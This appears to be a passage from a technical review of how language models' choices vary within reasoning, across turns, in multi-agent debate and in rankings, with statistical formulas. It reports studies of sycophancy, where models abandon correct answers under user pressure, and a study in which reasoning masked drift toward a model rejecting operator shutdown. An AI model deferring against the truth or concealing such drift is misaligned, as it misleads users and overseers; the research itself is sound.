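Models in which preference builds up step by step, such as decision field theory, reproduce the gap between forced answers and continuations. In these models, a forced answer is the option currently in the lead, and the continuations show which option eventually wins. In the earlier example that starts with a bias towards B, a forced answer at the start would always be B, but A wins 80% of complete runs when the threshold is 3. The threshold formula depends on the martingale property, because its derivation sets the expected change in A's chance of winning to zero.

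The lengths of the chains of thought on mathematics problems also fit a threshold rule, under which the model stops reasoning sooner when one option is clearly ahead. But this is weak support, because almost any theory would predict that easy problems need less text.

In decision field theory, each comparison loses influence at a fixed rate, which is harder to reconcile with the evidence. The false corrections had a large immediate effect that mostly disappeared, which is consistent with fading memory. Yet in the actress example, a false statement at token 34 determined nearly every ending. A single rate of forgetting is unlikely to explain both results, although they come from different models and tasks. A more natural explanation is that a sentence's influence depends on whether later text relies on it or corrects it.

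The investment results conflict with the model by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues. In their formula, deliberation reduces noise while the initial bias stays constant, so reasoning should raise $\kappa$ and leave $\alpha$ unchanged. But in Llama, Ministral and Gemma, $\alpha$ grew by a factor of 3 to 15. The reasoning text may add to position bias, for example if the model discusses the first option first and then builds on what it has written. Buchanan and Foster suggest something similar, but they did not analyse the text of the chains. They also compared only two conditions, and tracing how the bias grows would require several reasoning lengths.

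Most of this evidence comes from questions with correct answers. The martingale result and the formula for a changing group of chains follow from probability alone, so they apply to any choice, but the measured rates may not apply to preferences. Different chains can reach the same answer to a mathematics problem because that answer is right, and a contradiction can reveal an error. A preference between two films has no right answer for chains to agree on and no contradiction to reveal an error, so the favourite may change more often. It may also change less often if training has given the model a strong default.

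Kaplan (2026) provides evidence closer to value choices in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked it questions such as whether it would accept being stopped by its operator. With reasoning on, the harmful advice had no detectable effect on the model's answers, even when it made up three quarters of the training set, but with reasoning off, the answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased.

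A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler text seemed to hide about half as much, though Kaplan is less certain of that estimate. If it is right, part of the effect does not come from weighing reasons, and a model in which preference builds up from successive comparisons cannot explain that part.

Kaplan chose questions whose right answers no reasonable reviewer would dispute. Reasoning may therefore have returned the model to an answer from its earlier safety training, much as the mathematics model returned to the correct answer after a false correction. Jee and Shaw's film pairs would better test preferences that have no correct answer. Researchers could present the films in both orders, then force answers and generate continuations from several points in each chain, to see whether the favourite drifts and whether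 position bias grows as the model reasons.

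## How choices change across turns and in discussion between models

A model's preferred option can change between rounds of questioning, revision or discussion, as well as within one chain of thought. If a model recommends laptop A and the user asks "Are you sure?", it may switch to laptop B. Software can also make a model revise its own answer several times, or have several models read one another's answers and choose again.

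### A Markov chain of answers

A Markov chain describes a sequence of answers by giving each current answer a fixed probability of changing in the next round. Suppose a model that has just answered A changes to B with probability 0.1, and one that has just answered B changes to A with probability 0.3. If $p_t$ is the share of conversations that favour A after $t$ rounds, then

$$p_{t+1} = 0.9\,p_t + 0.3\,(1-p_t) = 0.3 + 0.6\,p_t$$

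The share stops changing at 0.75, and its distance from 0.75 shrinks to 60% of its previous size each round:

$$p_t = 0.75 + 0.6^t\,(p_0 - 0.75)$$

If A and B start with equal shares, A's share is 60% after one round, 66% after two and about 70% after three. In general, if the model switches away from A with probability $a$ and away from B with probability $b$ in each round, A's share tends to $b/(a+b)$, and the gap between A's share and this limit is multiplied by $1-a-b$ each round.

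Individual answers can keep changing while the overall share stays the same. When the share is steady at 75%, 7.5% of conversations move from A to B in each round and another 7.5% move from B to A, so the recommendation changes for 15% of users each round.

If $a$ and $b$ add up to 1, the model chooses A equally often whatever it said before, so each round is an independent sample. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) uses this idea to test whether behaviour carries over between turns. It checks whether a behaviour is more likely after a turn that showed it than after one that didn't.

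The chain assumes that only the current answer matters. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes a procedure that fits this assumption because it gives the model its latest answer but no earlier ones. In an ordinary chat, the model's input includes the whole conversation. The model might leave A only 5% of the time if its last two answers were both A, but 55% of the time if it has just switched to A. In the long run, nine in ten A answers follow another A, so the average chance of leaving A is still 10% and A's share still tends to 75%. But a model that has just switched to A would switch straight back 55% of the time, while the chain predicts 10%.

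Comparing shares cannot detect this kind of memory. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted Markov chains to repeated answers to mathematics questions. The simulated accuracy at turn 10 was off by 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Those errors are small enough for forecasting accuracy, but they don't show whether earlier answers matter, because the next share always follows from the current share and the average switching rates, whatever those rates depend on. A stricter test would compare conversations about the same question that have the same current answer but different earlier ones. Pooling questions would bias the test, because switches are more common on questions where the model is unsure, so a recent switch would predict another one even without memory.

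### The FlipFlop experiment

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, gave ten models seven classification tasks and then challenged each answer with one of five phrases. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. The rate of changed answers ranged from 10% for PaLM-Bison and 13% for GPT-4 to 69% for Llama 2 7B.

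How often models changed their answers depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. They changed 27% of answers after "Are you sure?" and 57% after "I don't think so, are you sure?", compared with 47% when the challenge came from a user who claimed a PhD in linguistics. Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Accuracy still fell because most first answers were right.

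All of these models are now obsolete. The experiment also never had a model answer again without being challenged, so the 46% figure doesn't show how many answers would have changed anyway. Laban and colleagues always took the most likely token, which rules out most sampling noise, but asking again creates a new prompt with its own choice probabilities.

### Separating noise, evidence and pressure

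A model may change its answer between turns because the second answer is a new random sample, because the conversation now contains relevant information, or because the model defers to someone who disagrees. Different mixtures of these causes can produce the same switching rate, so a study needs to vary one at a time to separate their effects.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
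| First answer and an answer in a fresh conversation | Random variation |
| Own earlier answer visible or hidden | Influence of the earlier answer |
| Same conversation with and without the challenge | Total effect of the challenge |
| Valid reason and invalid reason of similar length | Response to evidence |
| Worthless advice and no advice | Deference, or copying the advice |

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used several of these comparisons in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was a city's latitude, showed it advice attributed to another language model, then asked for a final answer. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set its answer and its stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. They either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The table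 gives the share of final answers that differed from the first.

| Advice | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | about 12% |
| Same as first answer | 0% | near 0% |
| Opposite | 39% | 85% |

The 12% follows from the published average of 32.5% for the hidden column. It reflects random switching plus any effect of the slightly different prompt. Showing Gemma its own answer eliminated this switching and more than halved the effect of opposing advice.

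Some of the 85% is a reasonable response to evidence, since an adviser with 90% accuracy deserves attention. With two options, an ideal reasoner would switch only when the adviser's accuracy was higher than its own confidence. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.92 for one with 60% and 0.96 for one with 70%. The 0.77 threshold is the clearest evidence of something other than learning, because the prompt said that 50% was chance. Gemma may have deferred to the adviser or repeated the option that the prompt had just mentioned.

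In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the visible first answer came from a different model. Gemma then switched 33% of the time, compared with 31% when the answer was hidden. The reluctance to switch therefore depends on which model the visible answer is attributed to, so the state in a Markov chain of conversations must include more than the current option. GPT-4o and o1-preview also switched less when they could see their own answers.

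### Tests of newer models

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They replayed a question and the model's own answer, added one line from the user and asked for the answer again. They also ran a control replay without the user's line, and measured the line's effect as the difference in how often the model changed its answer. Most of the tests used 240 short moral stories and asked the model to judge whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. Nine of the eleven models answered with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum.

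Stating the opposite opinion and merely questioning the answer affected different models. The table shows how many percentage points each line added to the switching rate.

| Model | User fairly confidently states the opposite view | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

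Across ten of the models, how easily a model gave way to one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to how easily it gave way to the other (rank correlation −0.01). A single score for how easily a model gives way would therefore be misleading. The two rankings agreed more closely when the models had to answer yes or no, so the result depends partly on the answer format.

Pressure affected close choices most. The stated opinion moved answers about 40 points more on stories where at least 4 of a model's 21 earlier samples had disagreed with the rest than on stories where all 21 had agreed. The same shift in logits moves a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 1, so this difference could arise even if models were no more deferential on close choices. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) makes the same general point, that a switching rate reflects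 both the strength of the influence and how firmly the model held its answer.

But even unanimous answers could change. In all 21 samples, Sonnet 5 judged it acceptable to clean an open wound by pouring water on it, and the control replay gave the same verdict. Adding a single line that stated the opposite opinion changed the verdict to "wrong". The line contained no argument, so the model was probably deferring to the stated opinion.

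Huang and Zhang also replayed answers that a model gave in only a minority of its samples. Under the fairly confident line, nine of ten models returned to their usual answer 33 to 77 points more often than in the control. Other lines had almost the same effect, whatever their content. Most of the changes were returns to the model's usual answer. A study that samples one first answer per question will include some of these cases and may count them as the model giving in to the user.

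Longer conversations give models more opportunities to switch. *FIGS* (2026) reports that 94% of the sycophancy failures identified in eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came after the first reply. This is weak evidence that models become easier to sway as a conversation continues, because a constant failure rate over ten replies would put 90% of failures after the first. The failure rate at each turn would show whether they do.

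### When reconsidering improves the answer

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small open models on multiple-choice questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Let $k$ be the share of right answers that become wrong and $c$ the share of wrong answers that become right. If the first accuracy is $a$, the challenge changes it by

$$(1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

The change is positive when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. That threshold is also the long-run share of right answers in a two-state Markov chain, so one round of challenge moves accuracy towards it. The table gives some results as percentages.

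| Model and questions | Reply limit | First accuracy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Long-run share | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 65.8 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 59 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 66.0 | 13.6 | 43.2 | 76 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 70.2 | 13.0 | 21.8 | 63 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 70.5 | 12.6 | 43.1 | 77 | +3.8 |
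| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 76.6 | 12.8 | 36.8 | 74 | −1.2 |

With longer replies, models corrected many more wrong answers, while the loss of right answers changed much less. Lee concludes that tests with short replies hide self-correction. Some of the gain may simply come from having room to reason, since the first answer was a letter with no reasoning and the second was the model's first chance to work through the problem. A control in which the model reasons at the same length without a challenge would show how much of the gain comes from the challenge.

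The long-run shares are also unlikely to predict the results of a long series of challenges. The questions a model still gets wrong after one round are probably harder than average, so the second round should correct a smaller share of them than the first did.

The arithmetic problems in Huang and Zhang's study distinguish reconsideration from deference more directly. When a user stated the opposite answer, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. Its replies often contained new calculations, most of which ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and it switched in 98% of the replies that contained no visible calculation. A study of preferences cannot score switches as right or wrong, so to make the same distinction it would have to vary the quality of the user's reasons.

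### Discussion as an exchange of votes

In multi-agent debate, several language models (or several copies of one) answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. A majority vote usually decides the final answer, so an improvement over a single model could come from the discussion or from the vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two effects by also taking a vote before any discussion.

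In one mathematical model of discussion, each agent's belief is a list of positive weights, one for each option. An agent draws its choice probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights, then uses those probabilities to draw an answer. On average, it picks each option in proportion to that option's weight. After each round, the agent counts how many of the agents it can see, including itself, chose each option, and adds that count to the option's weight.

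For example, five agents each give A a weight of 3 and B a weight of 2, so each picks A 60% of the time. If three of them choose A, which is the average result, the weights become 6 and 4, and A stays at 60%. If all five choose A, the weights become 8 and 2, and A rises to 80%. If none do, A falls to 30%.

An agent's expected belief stays the same during the discussion, so its belief is a martingale, like the forecasts of a finished chain of thought. This result requires that the agents each agent can see have, on average, the same belief as it does, and that every answer counts equally, however good the argument for it. Identical agents that all see one another meet the first condition at the start. The second is a strong assumption about language models, which read the arguments as well as the answers.

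The experiments used five agents and seven benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy, taking the best of nine debate setups for each model.

| Model | Single agent | Best debate | Vote without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting alone raised Qwen's average score by 4.9 points and Llama's by 10.4, more than the full debate procedure did for either model, so adding discussion reduced the average gain. For Qwen, the loss comes from one simple arithmetic benchmark, where voting scored 99% and the best debate setup scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both methods average about 73%. Llama's debate setup still trails voting by about 2 points when the arithmetic benchmark is excluded.

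Discussion can make a majority vote less accurate even if the agents' average accuracy stays the same. A majority of five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time is right about 68% of the time. If discussion made all five agree without changing how accurate each one is, the group would be right only 60% of the time. More rounds of discussion lowered accuracy in most of the setups that Choi and colleagues tested.

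The researchers also tried to push the discussion towards right answers. Locking an agent's answer as soon as it was correct raised Qwen's accuracy to about 83%, but this requires knowing the correct answer in advance. Having agents keep or adopt the previous round's majority answer brought accuracy to at most 76.3%, just below the plain vote.

### When discussion helps

Several replies from 2026 keep the mathematics but change an assumption. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that the expected belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence correlates with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gets an upward drift by training models to criticize what they read, provided the criticism favours the truth. Discussion should help under either set of conditions, but neither is guaranteed. A confidently wrong model would pull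 the group toward the wrong answer.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, group questions by the agents' answers before discussion. Suppose the first vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, only a minority of agents is right on 15, and no agent is right on the other 15. If discussion recovers 6 of the outvoted right answers, finds 1 that no agent had, and loses 2 that the vote had right, the net gain is 5. Discussion has the most to offer when the right answer was outvoted, because a vote can never recover it. If three agents choose B and two choose A, and they had no prior leaning, the arguments for A must outweigh B's one-vote lead.

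In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, discussion produced no upward drift in accuracy with Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. They also compared four agents discussing over five rounds with a vote among 20 separate answers, which matched the amount of computation. Discussion averaged 74.8% accuracy across eight sets of questions, and the vote averaged 71.6%. Most of that gap comes from one set of 60 moral questions, on which the vote scored 30% and discussion scored 50%. Without that set, the gap is 0.8 points, so the results are better evidence that discussion can help than that it usually does.

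For choices without a right answer, such as which of two films to recommend, the vote-counting model instead predicts that discussion moves some of the variation from within groups to between them. In the example with weights of 3 and 2, two agents initially agree 52% of the time. After one round, two agents from the same group agree about 54% of the time, while two from different groups still agree 52% of the time. Further rounds widen the difference. A user who sees one group agree may therefore overestimate how often another group would choose the same film. Repeating the whole discussion with new groups would reveal the variation between them, and a vote before each discussion would show whether discussion also changed which film wins most often.

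## Calculating ranking variability from formulas

Researchers who know the choice probabilities can calculate the probability of each possible ranking and the average disagreement between two rankings, instead of running the system many times. If they have only a sample of answers, they need further formulas to judge how reliable the estimated ranking is.

### The probability of an ordering

At temperature 1, the options A, B and C in the earlier example have choice probabilities of 0.5741, 0.3482 and 0.0777. Suppose a system builds a full ranking by the Plackett–Luce rule, which fills first place, removes the winner and chooses again from the rest. The probability of the order A, B, C is then

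$$P(A,B,C) = 0.5741 \times \frac{0.3482}{0.3482+0.0777} \approx 0.47$$

The same calculation gives the other five orders.

| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 46.9% |
| B, A, C | 30.7% |
| A, C, B | 10.5% |
| C, A, B | 4.8% |
| B, C, A | 4.2% |
| C, B, A | 2.9% |

*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes that under this model, the most likely ranking lists the options from highest weight to lowest. In this example, that ranking appears in fewer than half of draws, so most users who asked for a full ranking would get a different order from this one. The chance that two independent draws give the same full ranking is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the rankings, which is 33% here.

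Long rankings rarely repeat exactly. With ten options spaced one logit apart, each option ranks above the next in 73% of draws, but the most likely order appears in only 2%. Most of the other draws differ from it by a few swaps, so the 2% figure overstates the instability. Counting the pairs on which two rankings disagree gives a better measure.

### Expected disagreement between two rankings

Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that a ranking places option $i$ above option $j$. Two independent rankings disagree about the pair if the first places $i$ higher and the second places $j$ higher, or the reverse. Each case has probability $p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, so the expected number of disagreements over all pairs is

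$$E = \sum_{i<j} 2\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$$

Under Plackett–Luce, $p_{ij}$ is the weight of $i$ divided by the combined weight of $i$ and $j$, whatever other options are on the list. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) includes a proof.

| Pair | Probability of this order | Two rankings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A above B | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| A above C | 0.88 | 0.21 |
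| B above C | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Total | | 0.98 |

Two rankings therefore disagree on about one pair out of three. Each disagreement lowers Kendall's tau by 2/3, so tau averages 0.35. For the list of ten options, the formula gives an average of 6.2 disagreements out of 45 pairs and an average tau of 0.73, even though the most likely order hardly ever appears.

Adding up the pairs is valid because averages add even when the pairs within one ranking depend on each other. Multiplying their probabilities is not valid, because it assumes the pairs are independent. If three options have equal weights, each has a 1/3 chance of beating both others, but multiplying the two pairwise probabilities gives 1/4. In the example with A, B and C, multiplying the three chances of agreement gives a 29% chance that two rankings match completely, while the true chance is 33%.

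The next table shows how temperature affects both measures, assuming that it divides the logits at every place in the ranking.

| Temperature | Probability of A, B, C | Expected disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 47% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 32% | 1.32 |
| Random shuffle | 17% | 1.50 |

Systems with the same average disagreement can vary in different ways. If a system returns A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half, two runs disagree on the order of 1.5 pairs of options on average, the same as with random shuffling. But any two of its rankings either match completely or reverse each other. A report that gives the average should therefore also give the share of pairs of runs that match exactly.

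The formula extends to rankings from different prompts or models. If the first places $i$ above $j$ with probability $p$ and the second does so with probability $q$, they disagree about the pair with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

Suppose a model prefers A to B 90% of the time when A comes first in the prompt and 30% of the time when B does. Two answers to the same prompt differ 18% of the time when A comes first and 42% when B does, but two answers to prompts with opposite orders differ 66% of the time. Using the average preference of 60% gives a disagreement rate of 48%, which is correct only if each user gets a random order.

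### How many samples a probability needs

In practice, researchers have to estimate $p$ from a sample. If a model chooses A in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent answers, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

and the usual 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of $\hat p$. With 14 choices of A in 20 answers, $\hat p$ is 0.70, the standard error is 0.10 and the interval runs from 0.50 to 0.90.

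This interval works badly for small samples. If all 20 answers are A, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if B were impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the interval on simulated data. Even with 100 answers, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one contained it about as often as they should, even with small samples. The paper studies accuracy on benchmarks, but a choice between two options produces the same kind of yes-or-no data.

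The Wilson interval contains every value of $p$ that lies within $z$ standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error uses $p$ itself instead of $\hat p$:

$$(\hat p - p)^2 \le z^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

If $k$ of the $n$ answers chose A, solving this quadratic for $p$ gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{1}{n+z^2}\left(k + \frac{z^2}{2} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}\,\right)$$

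With $z = 1.96$, 14 out of 20 gives an interval from 0.48 to 0.85, and 20 out of 20 gives 0.84 to 1. Ten identical answers out of ten give a lower limit of only 0.72, so they are poor evidence that a model always makes the same choice.

To rank two options, a researcher needs to know which side of one half $p$ is on. Setting the distance from one half equal to 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate number of samples:

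$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

The required sample is about 380 for $p = 0.55$ and 20 for $p = 0.70$. Close choices need larger samples because of the denominator, and halving the distance between $p$ and one half roughly quadruples the sample. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves a similar rule for any number of answers, in which the required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers.

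These sample sizes do not guarantee a high chance of success. The formula sets the cutoff for a clear result at the true value of $p$, and the observed share falls short of its true value about half the time. With 20 answers, for example, a standard test needs at least 15 on one side, and an option with a true probability of 0.70 reaches that only 42% of the time. For an 80% chance of a clear result (80% power), the approximate sample size is

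$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| True probability | Samples from the simple formula | Samples for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 380 | 780 |
| 0.60 | 92 | 190 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 47 |

Both formulas fail for very one-sided choices. At $p = 0.90$, the first gives a sample size of two, but even if all the answers are identical, a two-sided test needs at least six to reach significance at the 5% level. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents software that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Fifteen is also a sensible minimum for repeated answers.

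Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 answers per pair, which seems few by this standard. If they were simple repeats, 20 answers would be enough to detect a 60–40 preference only about 13% of the time. Fitting one score per outcome helps by combining evidence from many pairs, but the gain depends on whether a single set of scores explains all of them.

Testing many pairs also produces false positives. A list of 50 items has 1,225 pairs, so if a model were indifferent between all of them, about 61 would appear to show a preference at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the cutoff from 1.96 to about 4.1 standard errors and the required sample for $p = 0.55$ from 380 to about 1,660. Arawjo considers this correction too cautious when comparisons share items, as they do in a ranking. A researcher who only wants the top few options can also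 save samples by not testing pairs lower in the ranking.

### The chance of getting two options in the wrong order

The same reasoning applies to any two estimated scores, including choice shares, Borda counts and fitted Bradley–Terry scores. Let $d$ be the true gap between the scores of options $i$ and $j$, $s_i$ and $s_j$ their standard errors, and $c_{ij}$ the covariance of their errors. If the errors are roughly normal, the estimates come out in the wrong order with probability

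$$P(\text{wrong order}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{s_i^2 + s_j^2 - 2c_{ij}}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, as before. Bowyer and colleagues give the standard error of a difference for independent samples, where the covariance is zero. Rankings seldom meet that condition.

Suppose a researcher asks for one choice among A, B and C 20 times and ranks the options by their shares. An answer that goes to A can't go to B, so the errors in their shares have a negative covariance of $-p_A p_B/n$. The true gap between the two shares is 0.226 and its standard error is 0.209, which gives a 14% chance that B comes out ahead of A. Leaving out the covariance would understate this chance as 7%. With 100 answers, the chance, with the covariance included, falls to 0.8%.

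Fitted scores can have the opposite problem. If two Bradley–Terry scores are 0.5 apart and each has a standard error of 0.3, the chance of the wrong order is 12% if the errors are independent but 5% if their correlation is 0.5. Fitting software should therefore report covariances as well as standard errors. It also has to handle options that won every comparison, whose best-fitting score would be infinite. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) describes a package that adds comparisons with an imaginary item, which keeps every score and standard error finite.

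The true gap is unknown, so a researcher has to use the estimated gap, which makes the result only a rough guide. It is still useful for long lists. If each of the 49 neighbouring pairs in a list of 50 had a 5% chance of being reversed, the published ranking would contain about 2.5 reversed pairs on average.

### What a majority vote can establish

Taking the most common of several answers makes the result more repeatable. With two options and $n$ independent answers, an option with probability $p$ wins with probability

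$$P(\text{win}) = \sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

plus half the probability of a tie if $n$ is even and a coin flip breaks ties. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses this formula with $p = 0.6$. The table also shows what happens at 0.4.

| Answers in the vote | Option with probability 0.6 wins | Option with probability 0.4 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
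| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 21 | 83% | 17% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With more than two options, the winner only needs more votes than each of the others. An option with a probability of 20% can win if the other 80% is spread over many options. The exact probability of winning is a sum over every possible division of the votes, which soon becomes impractical to calculate, as *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) points out. There are 231 ways to divide 20 votes among three options, but about 4 trillion ways to divide 100 votes among ten.

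A bound is easier to calculate. If the most likely of $m$ answers leads the next by a probability gap of $\gamma$, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over $K$ independent answers returns it with probability at least

$$1 - (m-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

For A, B and C, the gap is 0.226. The bound guarantees that A wins at least 84% of votes with 100 answers, but guarantees nothing with 20. The normal approximation for the wrong order is much more accurate. Since C hardly ever wins, the approximation implies that A wins about 86% of votes with 20 answers and 99% with 100. The bound is more useful for proving that the risk of missing the most likely answer falls exponentially as the number of answers grows.

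But the most likely answer may be wrong. In the last column of the table, a correct answer with a probability of 0.4 would win only 2% of votes over 101 answers, because sampling more answers makes the wrong one more likely to win. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) therefore distinguishes the chance that at least one sample is right, which keeps rising with more samples, from the accuracy of a vote, which levels off at the share of questions whose most common answer is right.

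Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared a vote over 64 answers with a single answer on 198 graduate-level science questions, using two small models. The vote was less accurate on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 66% for Llama-3-8B, yet average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Counting questions exaggerates the harm because it ignores the size of each change. If 10% of single answers to a question are right, a vote can lower accuracy by at most 10 points, but if 60% are right, it can raise accuracy by up to 40.

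Agreement may be even weaker evidence of correctness when models reason first, because a unanimous answer could be a mistake that the model makes consistently. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off across five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.

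For a preference with no right answer, the most common choice may be what a study wants to know, but a majority vote misleads by hiding how often the model picks something else. If a model picks film A 60% of the time and film B the rest of the time, votes over 101 answers would name A in 98% of repeated studies, but 40% of users who ask once would get B.

### Decision field theory with two options and a deadline

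The formulas so far take the choice probabilities as given or estimate them from answers. Decision field theory also predicts how these probabilities change during deliberation. In the earlier example, the preference difference $x$ starts at −1, which favours B. At each step, $x$ keeps a share $s = 0.9$ of its value and gains a random amount with mean 0.1 and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$. The mean of $x$ after $t$ steps is $m(t) = 1 - 2(0.9^t)$.

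The variance follows from a similar recursion. Multiplying $x$ by $s$ multiplies its variance by $s^2$, and the new random amount, which is independent of the past, adds $\sigma^2$:

$$V(t+1) = s^2\,V(t) + \sigma^2, \qquad V(0) = 0$$

Applying this repeatedly gives a geometric series:

$$V(t) = \sigma^2\big(1 + s^2 + \dots + s^{2(t-1)}\big) = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-s^{2t}}{1-s^2}$$

If $x$ is normally distributed, A leads at the deadline with probability

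$$P(A \text{ at } t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m(t)}{\sqrt{V(t)}}\right)$$

The last column of the table applies the disagreement formula $2p(1-p)$ to two runs with the same deadline.

| Deadline in steps | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of A | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 5 | −0.18 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.08 | 0.61 | 48% |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.75 | 38% |
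| No limit | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.81 | 31% |

With more deliberation, the choice becomes less repeatable at first and then more repeatable. After one step, nearly every run still follows the starting bias and picks B. After five, the bias has mostly faded but A's advantage has not yet built up, so two five-step runs disagree almost half the time. Disagreement is largest between runs with different deadlines. A run that stops after one step and a run that stops after 20 choose differently 72% of the time.

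Even with unlimited time, A's probability stays at 0.81, because memory loss discards old comparisons as fast as new ones arrive. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation tends to

$$\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{1+s}{1-s}}$$

where $\mu$ is the average gain per step. Here it is 0.87. Raising the memory to 0.99 would raise the ratio to 2.8 and A's probability above 0.99. With perfect memory, A's probability would approach 1.

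The table assumes normal noise, which can be a poor approximation for the first few steps. Suppose each step adds 0.5 with probability 0.6 or subtracts 0.5 with probability 0.4, which gives the same mean and nearly the same standard deviation. After one step, $x$ is either −0.4 or −1.4, so A cannot be ahead, although the formula gives it a 5% chance. After two steps, A leads in 36% of runs, twice the formula's 18%. After five steps, A leads in 37% of runs, compared with the formula's 42%.

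Busemeyer and Diederich justify the normal distribution by making each step very small, so that many independent comparisons contribute to the total. With a memory of 0.9 and larger steps, the latest few dozen comparisons always dominate the total, so the approximation improves as comparisons accumulate but never becomes exact. A language model that writes only a handful of sentences about two laptops would make few comparisons, so the approximation would be less accurate.

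### Three or more options

With more options, each one has its own mean preference, and the covariances between them matter as well as the variances. Let $\mu$ now be the column of average valences, meaning each option's average gain per step, and $Q$ the covariance matrix of those gains. With the feedback matrix $S$, the mean $\xi$ and covariance matrix $\Omega$ of the preference state follow

$$\xi(t+1) = S\,\xi(t) + \mu, \qquad \Omega(t+1) = S\,\Omega(t)\,S^{\mathsf T} + Q$$

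where $S^{\mathsf T}$ is $S$ with its rows and columns exchanged. These equations have the same form as those for the mean and variance of $x$.

Option A wins if its leads over B and C are both positive at the deadline. Both leads are differences between preferences, so a matrix can calculate them:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Gamma = L\,\xi(t), \qquad \Lambda = L\,\Omega(t)\,L^{\mathsf T}$$

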